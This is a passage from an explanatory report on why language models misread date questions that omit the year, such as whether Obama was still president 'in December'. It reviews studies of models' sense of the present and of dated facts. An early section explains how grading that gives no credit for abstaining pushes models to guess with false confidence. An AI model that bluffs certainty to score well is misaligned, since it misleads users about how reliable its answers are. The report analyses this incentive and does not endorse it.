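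| 1 (t = 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | "Yes" |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0 | "Year?" |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | −3 | −5 | 0 | "Year?" |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Under ordinary grading, a model that is 60% confident the answer is "Yes" scores best by saying "Yes" every time. Training for the highest score could therefore push its probability of saying "Yes" close to 100%. GPT-4.1 may thus give near-certain answers while being unsure about the year.

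Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" is also very common. Kalai and colleagues found it in nine of the ten widely used tests they examined. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

Automated tests may not be the only cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident replies to hedged ones, so a model could also learn from them not to ask "Year?" *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) includes both test scoring and the influence of human raters among several complementary explanations for false answers.

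### Betley's reply

Betley had cited the OpenAI research in his post, and he agrees that models probably answer this way because training teaches them to guess. But he points out that this does not explain why their guesses differ from a person's. The calculation supports him, because if the model instead thought there was a 70% chance that the grader expected "No", then "No" would be the best guess and ordinary grading would reward it. The scoring rule therefore explains why a model does not ask for the year, but not which year it chooses.

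The paper's theory of errors also leaves out this problem. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about cellphones. They say such ambiguities do not fit their definition of an error, because no one can identify the mistake from the question and answer alone. A yearless date question similarly omits information about what the user means.

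Betley's second objection is that the same incentive to guess should apply to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, yet they usually guess differently. He also believes that older models made up plenty of facts without showing this behavior, though he bases this on GPT-4o. The commenter would answer that GPT-4.1 had more training with automated graders. This could be true, but no one outside OpenAI can check unless the company publishes much more about how it trained the two models.

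Betley's third objection draws on the Alabama sentences. A commenter had argued that a one-word limit prevents a model from asking for clarification without disobeying the user. In the Alabama case GPT-4.1 could write a whole sentence, but it still didn't point out that the year was missing. Betley sees no hidden user intention that would make "In June, during the era of segregation" a good answer. Even a one-word limit doesn't always prevent a model from asking for clarification, since GPT-5 sometimes replied "Year?".

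The exam hypothesis is most convincing for Germany and Alabama, where certain periods are obvious choices for history tests. It is less convincing for mammoths. A test might well include a question about whether mammoths were alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids, but a test question about whether they were alive in December is hard to imagine. Gemini did consider possible tricks in the December question, but its stated interpretation covered all Decembers and did not involve guessing a year.

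### Can models tell that the year is missing?

A model could choose an unusual reading because it doesn't notice that the question has more than one. In *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024) tested whether earlier models could recognize questions whose answers depend on an unstated time. They labeled 8,162 questions by hand and found 3,879 ambiguous. One example is "Who was the president of NBC Universal?", because the company has had several.

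With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 identified 99.8% of the ambiguous questions, but it also labeled almost all of the clear ones as ambiguous, so only 48% of its labels were correct. Labeling every question as clear would have been correct 52% of the time. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 56%, but it missed about 60% of the ambiguous questions.

A less direct method worked better. The researchers added different years to the same question, such as "as of 2001?", and had a model compare the answers. If the answers differed, they counted the question as ambiguous. The Obama question, for example, would count as ambiguous if the answer was "Yes" for 2010 and "No" for 2020. The best version of this method, which used the open model Qwen with 110 billion parameters, was correct 65% of the time.

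These results come from older models and a different task from Betley's. Piryani and colleagues asked models whether a question was ambiguous, while Betley's models had to answer it. GPT-4 tended to call nearly every question ambiguous, which shows that a model can produce the right warning without being able to tell when it applies. The opposite can also happen, as when Gemini's trace mentioned the ambiguity but its final answer didn't account for it.

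Some models choose the reading that people expect. One commenter on Betley's post put the one-sentence Alabama question to Claude Sonnet 4 and told it not to search the web. Claude took "June" to mean the latest June, replying that it had no specific information about changes in June 2025 because its knowledge ended in January 2025. Another commenter asked Claude "What happened in May?" and then "What happened last May?", and the replies were almost identical. If these commenters used claude.ai, though, Claude had a date to count back from in its system prompt.

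## The case that models lack a fixed sense of the present

Reading "December" as last December requires at least a rough idea of today's date. A third explanation of the strange answers is that models lack that idea or don't use it, so they never work out which December was the most recent.

A person always has a value for u, the time of the question, but a model has to get this value, called its present anchor, from its training or prompt.

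A slightly outdated idea of the present can't explain the mammoth answer, and it doesn't easily explain the Obama answer either, because the correct answer is "No" for any date from January 2018 onward. Even without knowing the date, a model that has learned about events in 2024 could conclude that the present is 2024 or later, because a model can't run before its training text exists. That is enough to answer both questions, so models must be failing to apply even a rough idea of the present.

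### Training text without dates

In *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, Betley suggests why models might not learn to count back from today. Reddit readers take "In June" to mean the latest June because they know roughly when the post was written. Training text has no date labels, so a model lacks that information. Models learn by predicting the next token, and working out the right June doesn't improve those predictions unless the rest of the post reveals the year.

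A commenter added that training presumably presents documents out of chronological order. An undated document containing "Obama is President" also keeps influencing the model after that sentence stops being true.

A short calculation shows which answers this could explain. Suppose a model treats a question as a piece of undated text and guesses from the words when someone wrote it. Then:

P("Yes") = Σ P(u | question) × A(u), summed over all possible times u

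P(u | question) is the probability the model assigns to u as the time of writing. A(u) is 1 if "Yes" is correct at u on the most-recent reading, and 0 otherwise. For Obama, A(u) is 1 from January 2010 to November 2017. People had the most reason in those years to ask whether he was "still serving", so a model might put, say, 80% of the probability there and therefore give "Yes" a probability of 80%.

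For mammoths, A(u) is 0 for every date on which anyone could have written the question in English, so the probability of "Yes" is zero however unsure the model is about the date. Undated text alone could explain the Obama answer, but to get the mammoth answer, the model must also have dropped the most-recent reading or answered from a surface association. No one appears to have tested whether models guess a time of writing in this way.

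Dhingra, Cole and colleagues at Google (2021) pointed out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that a model may read both that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers. Without dates, it can end up with little confidence in either answer. To fix this, they put the year in front of each training text, for example "year: 2018". The model then learned P(y | x, t), the probability of some missing words y given the surrounding text x and the year t, instead of P(y | x).

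"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" trained two copies of the model T5 on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018, one with the year and one without, and then trained both on some fill-in-the-blank sentences. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. On a scale from 0 to 100, the copy with dates scored 29.6 for the years covered by the articles, and the copy without dates scored 28.1. For 2019 and 2020, the scores were 22.2 and 19.8. The wrong answers from the copy without dates were often names that had been more prominent during the training period.

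These gains are small and concern years, not months. Dhingra and colleagues left months for future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether dated text would teach a model what a bare "June" means. Some later systems also receive the date as a separate input. Two versions of one such system, *TiMoE* (2025), scored about 3% higher on time-related questions than models of similar size that had the date only in the prompt. But the usual pre-training methods still don't specifically model time, according to *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

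In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured which year models' answers match when a question doesn't give one. They collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, an open model with training text up to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers that were correct for 2022, without mentioning a date. Its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%, more than when they wrote the year into the question. Fine-tuning for 2010 instead raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. Llama 2 had therefore learned facts from several periods, and its default period was easy to change. Still, a default of 2019 would be recent enough for a correct "No" about Obama.

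Steffee's *why does chatgpt think mammoths were alive in december* reports a similar lag in ChatGPT. In 2025 he asked it whether there had been a US presidential election last week. ChatGPT answered "Yes", cited the elections of 7 November 2023, and then said there had been no presidential election "this year". It seems to have assumed that it was November 2023. That date is wrong, but mammoths were already extinct by then.

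### The year at which the tense changes

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University tested more directly whether models have a sense of the present. Their first method looks at how a model continues "In [year] there". The next word should be "was" or "were" if the year is 1960, while "will" is more likely if it is 2040.

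For each year y, they added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" to get p_y(past), and those of "is", "are" and "will" to get p_y(future). They grouped the present with the future because "In 2025 there is" can introduce either. The associative current year is the first year for which

p_y(past) < p_y(future)

Across 13 base models, the associative current year differed from the year a model's training text ended by 0.85 years on average. Llama 3.1, for example, has training text up to December 2023 but changed tense at 2022. An earlier method, which estimated these end dates from how well a model predicts text from different months, was off by 2.71 years on average.

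Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. One model, OLMo2-7B, changed tense at 2024 when the prompt contained only a year, but at January 2029 when it also contained a month.

A second version of the test put the verb first, as in "The party was fun in [year]". The words before the year are always the same, so the probabilities of the full sentences show which years a model finds likely. In all six models, the probability of the past-tense sentences rose toward the end of the training period and then dropped sharply. The models therefore favored recent years for ordinary sentences about a party or the weather, much as a person would. A sentence about Obama or slavery might make a different period more likely, but the researchers didn't test such sentences.

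All of this suggests that models have something like a present. Word counts can produce it too, though. OLMo2's developers published its training text, which came in two stages, first a large collection of web pages and then a smaller, more carefully selected mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted verb forms in samples from both stages and applied the same rule to the counts:

| Source of the estimate | Current year after stage 1 | Current year after stage 2 |
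|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of verbs directly after "In [year] there" | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of verbs in the same sentence as "in [year]" | 2017 | 2023 |

So simply counting which verbs follow each year would give almost the same result as the finished models. The models' probabilities for past and future verbs also matched these counts better than they matched the overall frequency of each tense.

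The researchers then looked for the mechanism inside OLMo2-7B. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in steps called layers. They found a single direction in these numbers, at the last token of the year, that determined the tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt containing another year, the verb changed to match that year. This worked from layer 4 to layer 22. With a random direction, the verb matched the other year in only 14% of cases, the share in which both years required the same tense anyway.

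In several early layers, taking the replacement value from arithmetic, such as the number 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is", worked about as well as taking it from a date. In those layers, the model seems to encode that 1789 looks like a past year, whether or not the prompt uses it as one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compare choosing a verb tense to recalling a fact. A model links 1960 to the past tense just as it links France to Paris. It can choose the right verb without comparing 1960 with today's date, so the associative current year is closer to a set of surface associations than to time tracking. The associative current year also depends on a year in the prompt, and "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" doesn't contain one.

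### The year a model gives when asked

The second measure, the declarative current year, is the average of the years the model gave in response to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year".

Before post-training, OLMo2 had no stable answer. The version with about 1 billion parameters gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and the larger version averaged 2016. Both assigned a probability of only about 6% to the years they gave. After fine-tuning on example answers, the first step of post-training, both versions gave 2023 for every prompt, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger.

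The researchers repeated this fine-tuning on altered data to find out where 2023 came from. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 each time, but with a probability of only 19%. When they added 200 to all the years in the data, the model answered 2223. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to name one year consistently, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it names.

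The model that gave 2223 as the current year still changed tense at 2022. The tense task and the direct question also seem to rely on different processes. The researchers switched off parts of OLMo2-7B and found that the processing of the year was consistently important for the tense task. The parts that mattered for the direct question changed with its wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:".

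A model can therefore name the correct year without using it elsewhere. GPT-4.1 can probably name a year too, because developers post-train such models heavily. But Betley's questions don't ask for the year, so the model would have to consider the date unprompted.

### Telling a model what year it is

Developers usually deal with a model's outdated sense of the present by putting the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the prompt "The current year is [target year]" for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used two versions of OLMo2-1B, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one whose fine-tuning examples included a system prompt stating the year.

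The second copy named exactly the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its tense changed at the right year in only 1.7%. For the ordinary copy, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Other models also adjusted their stated year more easily than their tense in most cases:

| Model | Named the year in the prompt | Changed tense at that year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
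| Gemma 3, 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model scored 53.3% on tense, the highest of any model in this test. Larger models did not always do better. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was better at adjusting its tense than at naming the year.

The 1.7% figure may overstate the problem in normal use. OLMo2-1B's tense always changed between 2019 and 2030, whatever year the prompt gave. Its exact matches, about six of the 351, must therefore all fall within those 12 years, so the model was right for about half of them. A chatbot usually needs to adjust by only a few years from the end of its training text. The result still shows that a stated date far from OLMo2-1B's training period has little effect on its tense.

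Directly changing the model's internal numbers worked better for tense. This moved the associative current year to within six years of the target for all eight targets tried, including 1988 and 2223, but the edited models still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. A separate edit changed the year they gave but left the associative current year near 2020.

News reports contain a few cruder examples of the same confusion. Futurism reported that one of Google's AI Overviews correctly gave the current year as 2026 but listed next year as 2028. Another stated that "the current year is 2025 (as of early 2026)". Google had told Android Authority (2025) the previous May that it was working on an update for errors about the current year. The screenshots don't show what date, if any, the system had received, so we can't tell whether it lacked a date or misused one.

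### When a model has to infer the year

The tense test works when the year is written in the prompt. In two appendices, van Adrichem and colleagues tried prompts that only imply the year, which are closer to Betley's questions. They tested the 1-billion and 7-billion versions of OLMo2, before and after fine-tuning.

The first set had 29 sentence openings about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. If the models had worked out each date and compared it with their present, the future tense should have become more likely for later events. It didn't, and the past tense stayed the most likely throughout. The word "During" may be partly responsible, since people often use it to describe events that are over.

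The questions in the second set asked for the latest example of something that changes regularly, such as the host of the Winter Olympics. They covered 18 topics, including the US president and the German chancellor, with three wordings each. A model that answers "PyeongChang" to the Olympics question is behaving as if the year is between 2018 and 2021.

Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts, an answer that had once been correct for 81%, and a made-up answer for 15%. After fine-tuning, they gave the current answer 25% of the time, made one up 5% of the time, and declined to answer 54% of the time. The years implied by their answers were closer to 2023 but still varied by topic.

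These prompts include the words "most recent", so the intended period was clear, but the models still often failed to find the latest fact. A model could therefore correctly interpret a yearless date question as asking about the most recent occurrence and still get the answer wrong. However, these models are much smaller than GPT-4.1, and the researchers did not test yearless date questions.

### Claude and GPT-5 with the date

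If models give the strange answers because they don't know the date, telling them the date should make those answers less common. One commenter on Betley's post put his questions to Claude Sonnet 4 on claude.ai and, after discarding a run with web search on, couldn't reproduce any of the failures. Betley replied that only some of the questions trigger failures in Claude models. He had used Claude without a system prompt and posted screenshots of failures by Opus and Sonnet.

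We would expect this pattern if the date in claude.ai's system prompt helps. Claude's reply about Alabama in June 2025 also suggests that it helps, since the year probably came from that prompt.

But the two sets of tests differed in more than the date. The claude.ai prompt contains many other instructions, which could also change how Claude handles an unclear question. The commenter and Betley may have used different versions of the model, and neither reports how often each answer appeared over repeated runs. To measure the effect of the date, someone would have to add it to an otherwise empty prompt and keep everything else the same.

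GPT-5 may be a counterexample. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for the current date through OpenAI's API, which lets programs use the model directly. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that the model gave the right date, though he had not supplied it. It did so again, in French, when he added a system prompt telling it to speak French. He concluded that OpenAI adds a hidden prompt containing the date.

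Betley published his results the following month. If he also used the API, GPT-5 probably had the date when it gave the human answer even less often than GPT-4.1. He doesn't say whether the model had the date, so this is only an inference. If it is correct, having the date was not enough to make GPT-5 use the most-recent reading, at least with most of its reasoning switched off.

### Older models and the invented calendar

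Betley hypothesizes that undated training text causes the problem, but he notes that older models should then have it too. GPT-4o also learned from text without date labels, yet it usually answers as a person would. Something else must explain the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Post-training is a possible cause, because it determines how a model uses what it learned earlier. But more post-training doesn't necessarily weaken a model's sense of the present. In OLMo2, the year the model stated as current stayed almost the same through the later stages of post-training, which included reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 might still be able to give the current year as well as GPT-4o can but use it less often when a question omits the year, though no one has published a test of this.

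One commenter also objects that people take a month to mean the most recent one even in a calendar they have just learned, such as an invented 14-month calendar.

His example includes today's date, but the questions Betley quotes do not. Without the date, the commenter would still know that the question was about the latest such month, but he might not know the year. A model in the same position should reply "Year?" to the question about Germany, as GPT-5 sometimes did to Betley's questions. It should still answer "No" about the mammoths, because they were extinct in every year it could reasonably consider.

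## Whether models tie office holders to the right years

If a model's answer depended only on the link between "Obama" and "president", it would be the same whether the question specified 1998 or 2011. Several groups of researchers have tested how much a stated year matters. Their questions included a year, so the results are indirect evidence about yearless questions. They show what models know about dates and whether they apply that knowledge when given the year.

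### The same name in two different years

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, ran the most direct test, using a collection of dated facts they call TimeStress. They give a model the question "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" followed by "Barack Obama", and measure the probability it assigns to the name. Then they do the same with 1998. The model passes if

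P(Barack Obama | president of the USA, 2011) > P(Barack Obama | president of the USA, 1998)

A date counts as correct if all of it falls within the validity period, and as incorrect if none of it does. For Obama, the correct years are 2010 to 2016. His presidency covers only part of 2009 and 2017, so the researchers call those years transitional and leave them out of the scores.

TimeStress has 2,003 well-known facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 86 kinds of relation, such as marriages, sports teams and heads of state. Each fact was true for a single period that lasted more than three years and ended before 2021. The tested dates extend up to five times the period's length on either side of its midpoint, but never past 2020. For Obama's eight years as president, that would mean dates from 1973 to 2020.

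The researchers tested nine open models from 2024, each in a pre-trained and a post-trained version, for 18 in total. The best five passed between 78% and 87% of the comparisons. A model that relied only on the link between name and office would treat both years alike and pass about half of the comparisons by chance. Even the models with fewer than 500 million parameters did better than that, so the models do not rely on that link alone when a question states a year.

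The comparison tests whether the year moves the probability in the right direction, so a model can pass and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a model assigns Obama a probability of 30% for 2011 and 10% for 1998. It passes, but if it assigns Bill Clinton 40% for 2011, it is more likely to name Clinton than Obama for that year.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues also counted the facts on which a model never failed a comparison, which is a very demanding standard. A fact with 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, the averages in TimeStress, allows 11 × 74 = 814 comparisons. To pass them all, the model must give every correct date a higher probability than any incorrect one.

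The post-trained Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters did best by this measure, with a perfect record on about 17% of facts when the dates were whole years and 11% when months and exact days also counted. Most other models stayed below 3%. A different model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest pass rate.

The paper's conclusion gives 6% instead of 11%. The results, the published abstract and a French version of the paper, *Connaissances factuelles dans les modèles de langue* (2025), all give 11%, so the 6% is probably left over from an earlier draft. Neither figure means that the best model is wrong about the other 89% or 94% of the facts, because one misplaced year out of dozens is enough to prevent a perfect record.

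### Mistakes far outside the term

A model might make an understandable mistake, such as placing the start of a term a year too early, as a person would. To see how many mistakes were of this kind, Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts that a model knew almost perfectly, with a pass rate of at least 95%. They measured how far the dates it still got wrong were from the middle of the validity period, as a multiple of the period's length. The second column below converts this distance into years for an eight-year term like Obama's.

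| Distance from the middle of the term | Equivalent for Obama | Share of mistakes, plain text | Share of mistakes, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2004 or earlier | 28% | 34% |
| 2 or more | 1996 or earlier | 13% | 19% |
| 3 or more | 1988 or earlier | 9% | 12% |
| 4 or more | 1980 or earlier | 5% | 7% |

The researchers point out that someone who knows when a fact held would not make the distant mistakes. For example, anyone who knows that Obama took office in 2009 can rule out 1980. But the table also shows that mistakes cluster near the term. Only 28% of them are at a distance of 1 or more, even though most of the tested dates are.

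### From years to months

If Obama was president for all of 2011, he was president in December 2011. A model that compares dates can infer the second fact from the first. TimeStress tests for this inference by adding a random month, or a month and a day, to each year.

The five most robust models often failed to carry their knowledge of a fact from one level of date detail to another. When a model answered every question about a fact correctly at one level, it made at least one error at another level in 38% of cases on average. The largest Gemma 2 model had a perfect record for months on 70% of the facts for which it had a perfect record for years. When the researchers explained in the prompt that a fact valid for a year holds on every date in that year, the average success rate rose from 62% to 68% in plain text but did not change substantially in the chat format, where it was already 68%.

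The 38% figure exaggerates the problem because a single failed comparison among hundreds counts as losing the fact. The result still matters for the Obama question because adding a month can disturb an answer that was reliable with the year alone. But in TimeStress the month always came with a year, so the experiment doesn't show what a month does alone.

### A link that includes the year

The TimeStress results rule out the explanation that models only link a name to an office, regardless of date. Models could still be linking the name, office and year because they appear together in text. Texts about 2011 often mention "President Obama" and texts about 1998 hardly ever do, so a model that learned only which words appear together would favor Obama for 2011 without representing that year as falling between the start and end of his term.

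The association formula from earlier in the report can include such links:

log P(Obama | office, year) = log P(Obama) + Ψ(Obama, office) + Ψ(Obama, year) + Ψ(Obama, office with year)

The first two terms on the right are the same for every year. The last two change with it. Time tracking works differently. If a is the start of the validity period and b its end, a model that tracks time checks whether

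a ≤ year ≤ b

and gives the same answer for every year inside the period, whether or not many texts discuss that year. The two mechanisms agree on most ordinary questions, which is why high accuracy can't tell them apart. They differ in the details:

| Comparison | Name and office only | Link that includes the year | Time tracking with known dates | TimeStress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years inside the term and outside it | No difference | Higher inside | Higher inside | Higher inside |
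| Near and distant years outside the term | No difference | Falls as texts connect the name and year less | Equally low | Falls gradually |
| The first and last years of a term and its middle years | No difference | Higher at the ends, if texts mention those years more | No higher at the ends | Reported differently in the two versions |
| A fact known for a year, then asked for a month | No difference | May be lost | Kept | Often lost |

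Links could produce the gradual fall, but so could a model that tracks time and is unsure when the term began. For any given year, such a model would give Obama the probability that a ≤ year ≤ b. If it assigned a 10% chance to his term having begun by 2008, it would give him about 10% for 2008 and less for 2000. The published curve also averages over all the facts and all 18 models. Averaging many sharp steps in slightly different places produces a slope even if no single model has one.

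The years at the ends of a term make a better test, because uncertainty about the dates would lower their probability. Obama held office for only 20 days of 2017, so a model that tracks time should not give that year a higher probability than 2013. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that models favor the years in which a fact begins or ends, such as the first or last year of a presidential term, because texts connect the fact with those years more often.

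The English and French versions of the paper describe the result differently. In English, Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that transitional years scored significantly higher than incorrect years. In French, they write that these years scored higher than correct ones. The French wording fits their explanation, which compares the ends of a term with the years between them. The English wording is much less informative, because a year partly inside a term should score higher than one entirely outside it under either mechanism. The researchers also did not count how often each year appears in texts, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

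In a yearless date question, a model that relies on a link that includes the year can't use that link, so it has only the link between name and office. A model that tracks time still has the start and end of the term, but it needs a reference time to compare them with.

### Questions that lose their date

A model can answer a dated question correctly without using the date. For example, "Who was US president during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962?" can be answered from the event alone, but "Who was US president in 1962?" requires the year. In other cases, the expected answer may be the best-known office holder, whom a model would name for almost any year.

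*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* runs eight tests of how six widely used models handle time in factual questions, without giving the models worked examples. According to the paper, models have limited success on such questions because they often misunderstand the period a question refers to or ignore time altogether. Asking the same question again without its date would help detect whether a model ignores time. If the answer stays the same, a correct answer to the dated question is no evidence that the model used the date.

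### When several names compete

TimeStress compares one name across different years. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead asks models to produce the name, so they have to choose Obama over Clinton and Bush. It tested 15 models with questions about countries, athletes, companies and other organizations. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for three of them. Phi-4 is a much smaller open model from Microsoft.

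| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the holder on a given date | 72.0 | 67.3 | 47.8 |
| Name the holder from the start and end dates | 75.8 | 73.6 | 56.7 |
| Reject a date before the records begin | 98.2 | 77.2 | 22.2 |
| Reject a date in 2050 | 99.4 | 78.7 | 96.3 |
| Put two holders in order, with dates given | 95.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| Put two holders in order, without dates | 87.0 | 82.1 | 85.0 |
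| Name the holder a given number of days later | 44.7 | 30.7 | 27.6 |

The overall scores understate how well models answer questions about presidents. Scores for heads of state averaged about 80 across the models, compared with 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organizations. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached about 90 for heads of state. Zhu and colleagues think models score higher on heads of state because public sources cover these leaders in more detail.

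Questions with impossible dates help test whether a model uses the date or only associates an office with famous names. One asks who was president of the United States on 1 December 1712, more than 75 years before the office existed. The correct answer is "Unknown", but a model that ignored the date might answer George Washington. GPT-4o almost always answered "Unknown".

A high rejection rate can have another cause. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rejected 96% of the dates that were too early and 98% of those in 2050, but it named the right holder on an ordinary date only 33% of the time. It may have tended to answer "Unknown". Phi-4 rejected nearly all the dates in 2050 but only 22% of the early ones. A model that compared each date with a validity period should reject both kinds at about the same rate, so the gap suggests that Phi-4 relied at least partly on something else, such as 2050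 looking like a future year.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced dates with events, such as "When Barack Obama was the president of the United States". The model has to work out the period from the name and use it to find another fact, which is the kind of step that time tracking requires. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.7 with dates to 75.0 with events, and Phi-4's fell from 64.0 to 49.6. However, one of the published examples asks which basketball team Kobe Bryant played for when George W. Bush was president. Bryant spent his whole professional career with the Los Angeles Lakers, so a model can answer correctly by linking his name to the team, without knowing when Bush was president.

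Questions that give the gap in days are harder to answer from associations in text. One question says that Bush was president on 11 July 2007 and asks who held the office 2,130 days later, which is May 2013. Text is unlikely to connect "2,130 days" with Obama, so a model has to work out the new date before it can recall a name. GPT-4o scored 44.7 when the gap was in days and 59.6 when it was in years. Arithmetic therefore causes part of the difficulty, and the scores are little evidence of whether models would fail once they had the right date.

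A prominent name in the prompt can also outweigh the date in the question. When Zhu and colleagues asked about a past date but added a passage about the current office holder, Phi-4 gave the answer in the passage 78% of the time, up from 7% without the passage. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 0.8% to 15%.

### Sorting presidents with GPT-4.1

EvolveBench does not include GPT-4.1, the model that produced Betley's table of answers. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested it along with GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* They were motivated by finance, where researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date before asking it to forecast stock prices. That instruction works only if the model understands the order of events.

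Before each sorting task, the model had to give the year each president took office, and the task included only the presidents it got exactly right. Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump were excluded from the start because their terms were not consecutive. Some trials used all 43 remaining presidents, so GPT-4.1 must have given the correct starting year for every one, including Washington and Obama. This is the best evidence that its "Yes" to Betley's questions does not come from ignorance of when they served.

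GPT-4.1 then had to put shuffled lists in order, with 20 trials for each list length. Kendall's τ, in the last column, measures how many pairs are in the right order, from 1 for all of them to −1 for none. A value of 0.93 means about 96% of pairs are in the right order.

| Presidents in the list | Perfect lists | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 0.997 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.960 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.932 |
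| 20 | 10% | 0.929 |
| 30 | 0% | 0.948 |
| 43 | 0% | 1.000 |

In the last row, GPT-4.1 ordered the complete list almost flawlessly but never produced a perfect answer, because in 95% of these trials it added presidents who were not in the prompt. The prompt already had 43 names, so the only presidents left to add were Cleveland and Trump. GPT-4.1 seems to have reproduced the sequence of presidents instead of sorting the names it received. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman likewise conclude that it has learned the whole timeline and has more trouble with a random part of it.

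A model can also produce correct results without comparing dates if it has memorized the order of office holders. That order places Obama after Bush, but it doesn't show whether Obama was still in office in a particular December.

The researchers repeated the sorting task with events from the twentieth century, again after checking that GPT-4.1 knew the years. It ordered every pair correctly, but only 45% of the lists of five and 10% of the lists of ten. With events mostly 50 to 200 years apart, the rates were 55% and 20%. A model that compared known years should order 1912 and 1914 as easily as 1712 and 1914, so if closer events were harder to order, that would suggest the model was using a vaguer sense of when things happened. But 45% and 55% of 20 trials are 9 and 11 lists, a difference that could easily be chance.

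### Could a president have used this?

The task that most resembles time tracking asks whether something was possible. For example, could a given president have flown in an airplane while in office? The answer depends on whether the president's term overlaps with the period in which airplanes existed. GPT-4.1 answered at least 98% of such questions correctly in groups of 6 and 20. (The figures for groups of 10 are identical to those printed for a different test, so one set is probably a copying error.)

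GPT-4.1 gave these answers without writing out any reasoning, and it had to choose between "Possible" and "Not possible", much as Betley's questions required a one-word answer. So it can often reject a false statement about a president because the timing is wrong, even under these constraints. This makes its "Yes" about Washington in December more surprising if we assume it took the question to mean last December.

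Word associations could still account for much of this success. Texts often mention recent presidents together with airplanes but rarely mention George Washington with them. The mistakes partly fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 judged it possible that Obama and George W. Bush used generative AI while president, though the researchers date its wide use to around 2020. Both men are recent enough to appear in texts about modern technology. The model may instead have been unsure when generative AI began, as the researchers checked its knowledge of inventions less carefully than its knowledge of presidents' terms.

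In a second version, which doesn't involve inventions, the question is whether several presidents were all alive at the same time. When they were, GPT-4.1 was right 87% of the time for groups of two presidents, 80% for three and 62% for four. When the lifetimes did not all overlap, its accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%. These rates are for prompts with six groups that all had the same correct answer. Finding a common period for four people requires combining eight dates, while the Obama question requires only one term and one date.

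### What more reasoning changes

Models sorted presidents much more accurately when they reasoned more. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort. At medium and high effort, it ordered every list perfectly, including the list of all 43 presidents. At low effort, it missed one list of 25. At minimal effort, the setting Betley used, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4.1 on long lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sorted perfectly when it could reason at length before answering, but made frequent errors when it could not.

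The gain was even larger when the model first had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia. GPT-4.1 never selected the right set in 100 trials, and every time it included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born in neither state. Claude succeeded twice without extended reasoning and 98 times with it. GPT-5 at medium effort succeeded every time. So by 2025, models with enough reasoning had perfect or nearly perfect scores on tasks that the same models failed without it. The error rates of TimeStress's 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to what later systems can do.

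In one reasoning trace, Claude sorted a list of 30 presidents by writing out the presidents' terms in office, marking the names that were not on the list, and then giving the order. Writing out dates like this would let a model explicitly compare a term with a stated year, but it would not supply a missing year. Gemini's reasoning about the mammoths did not supply one either.

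## Whether models reason about time when the facts are supplied in the prompt

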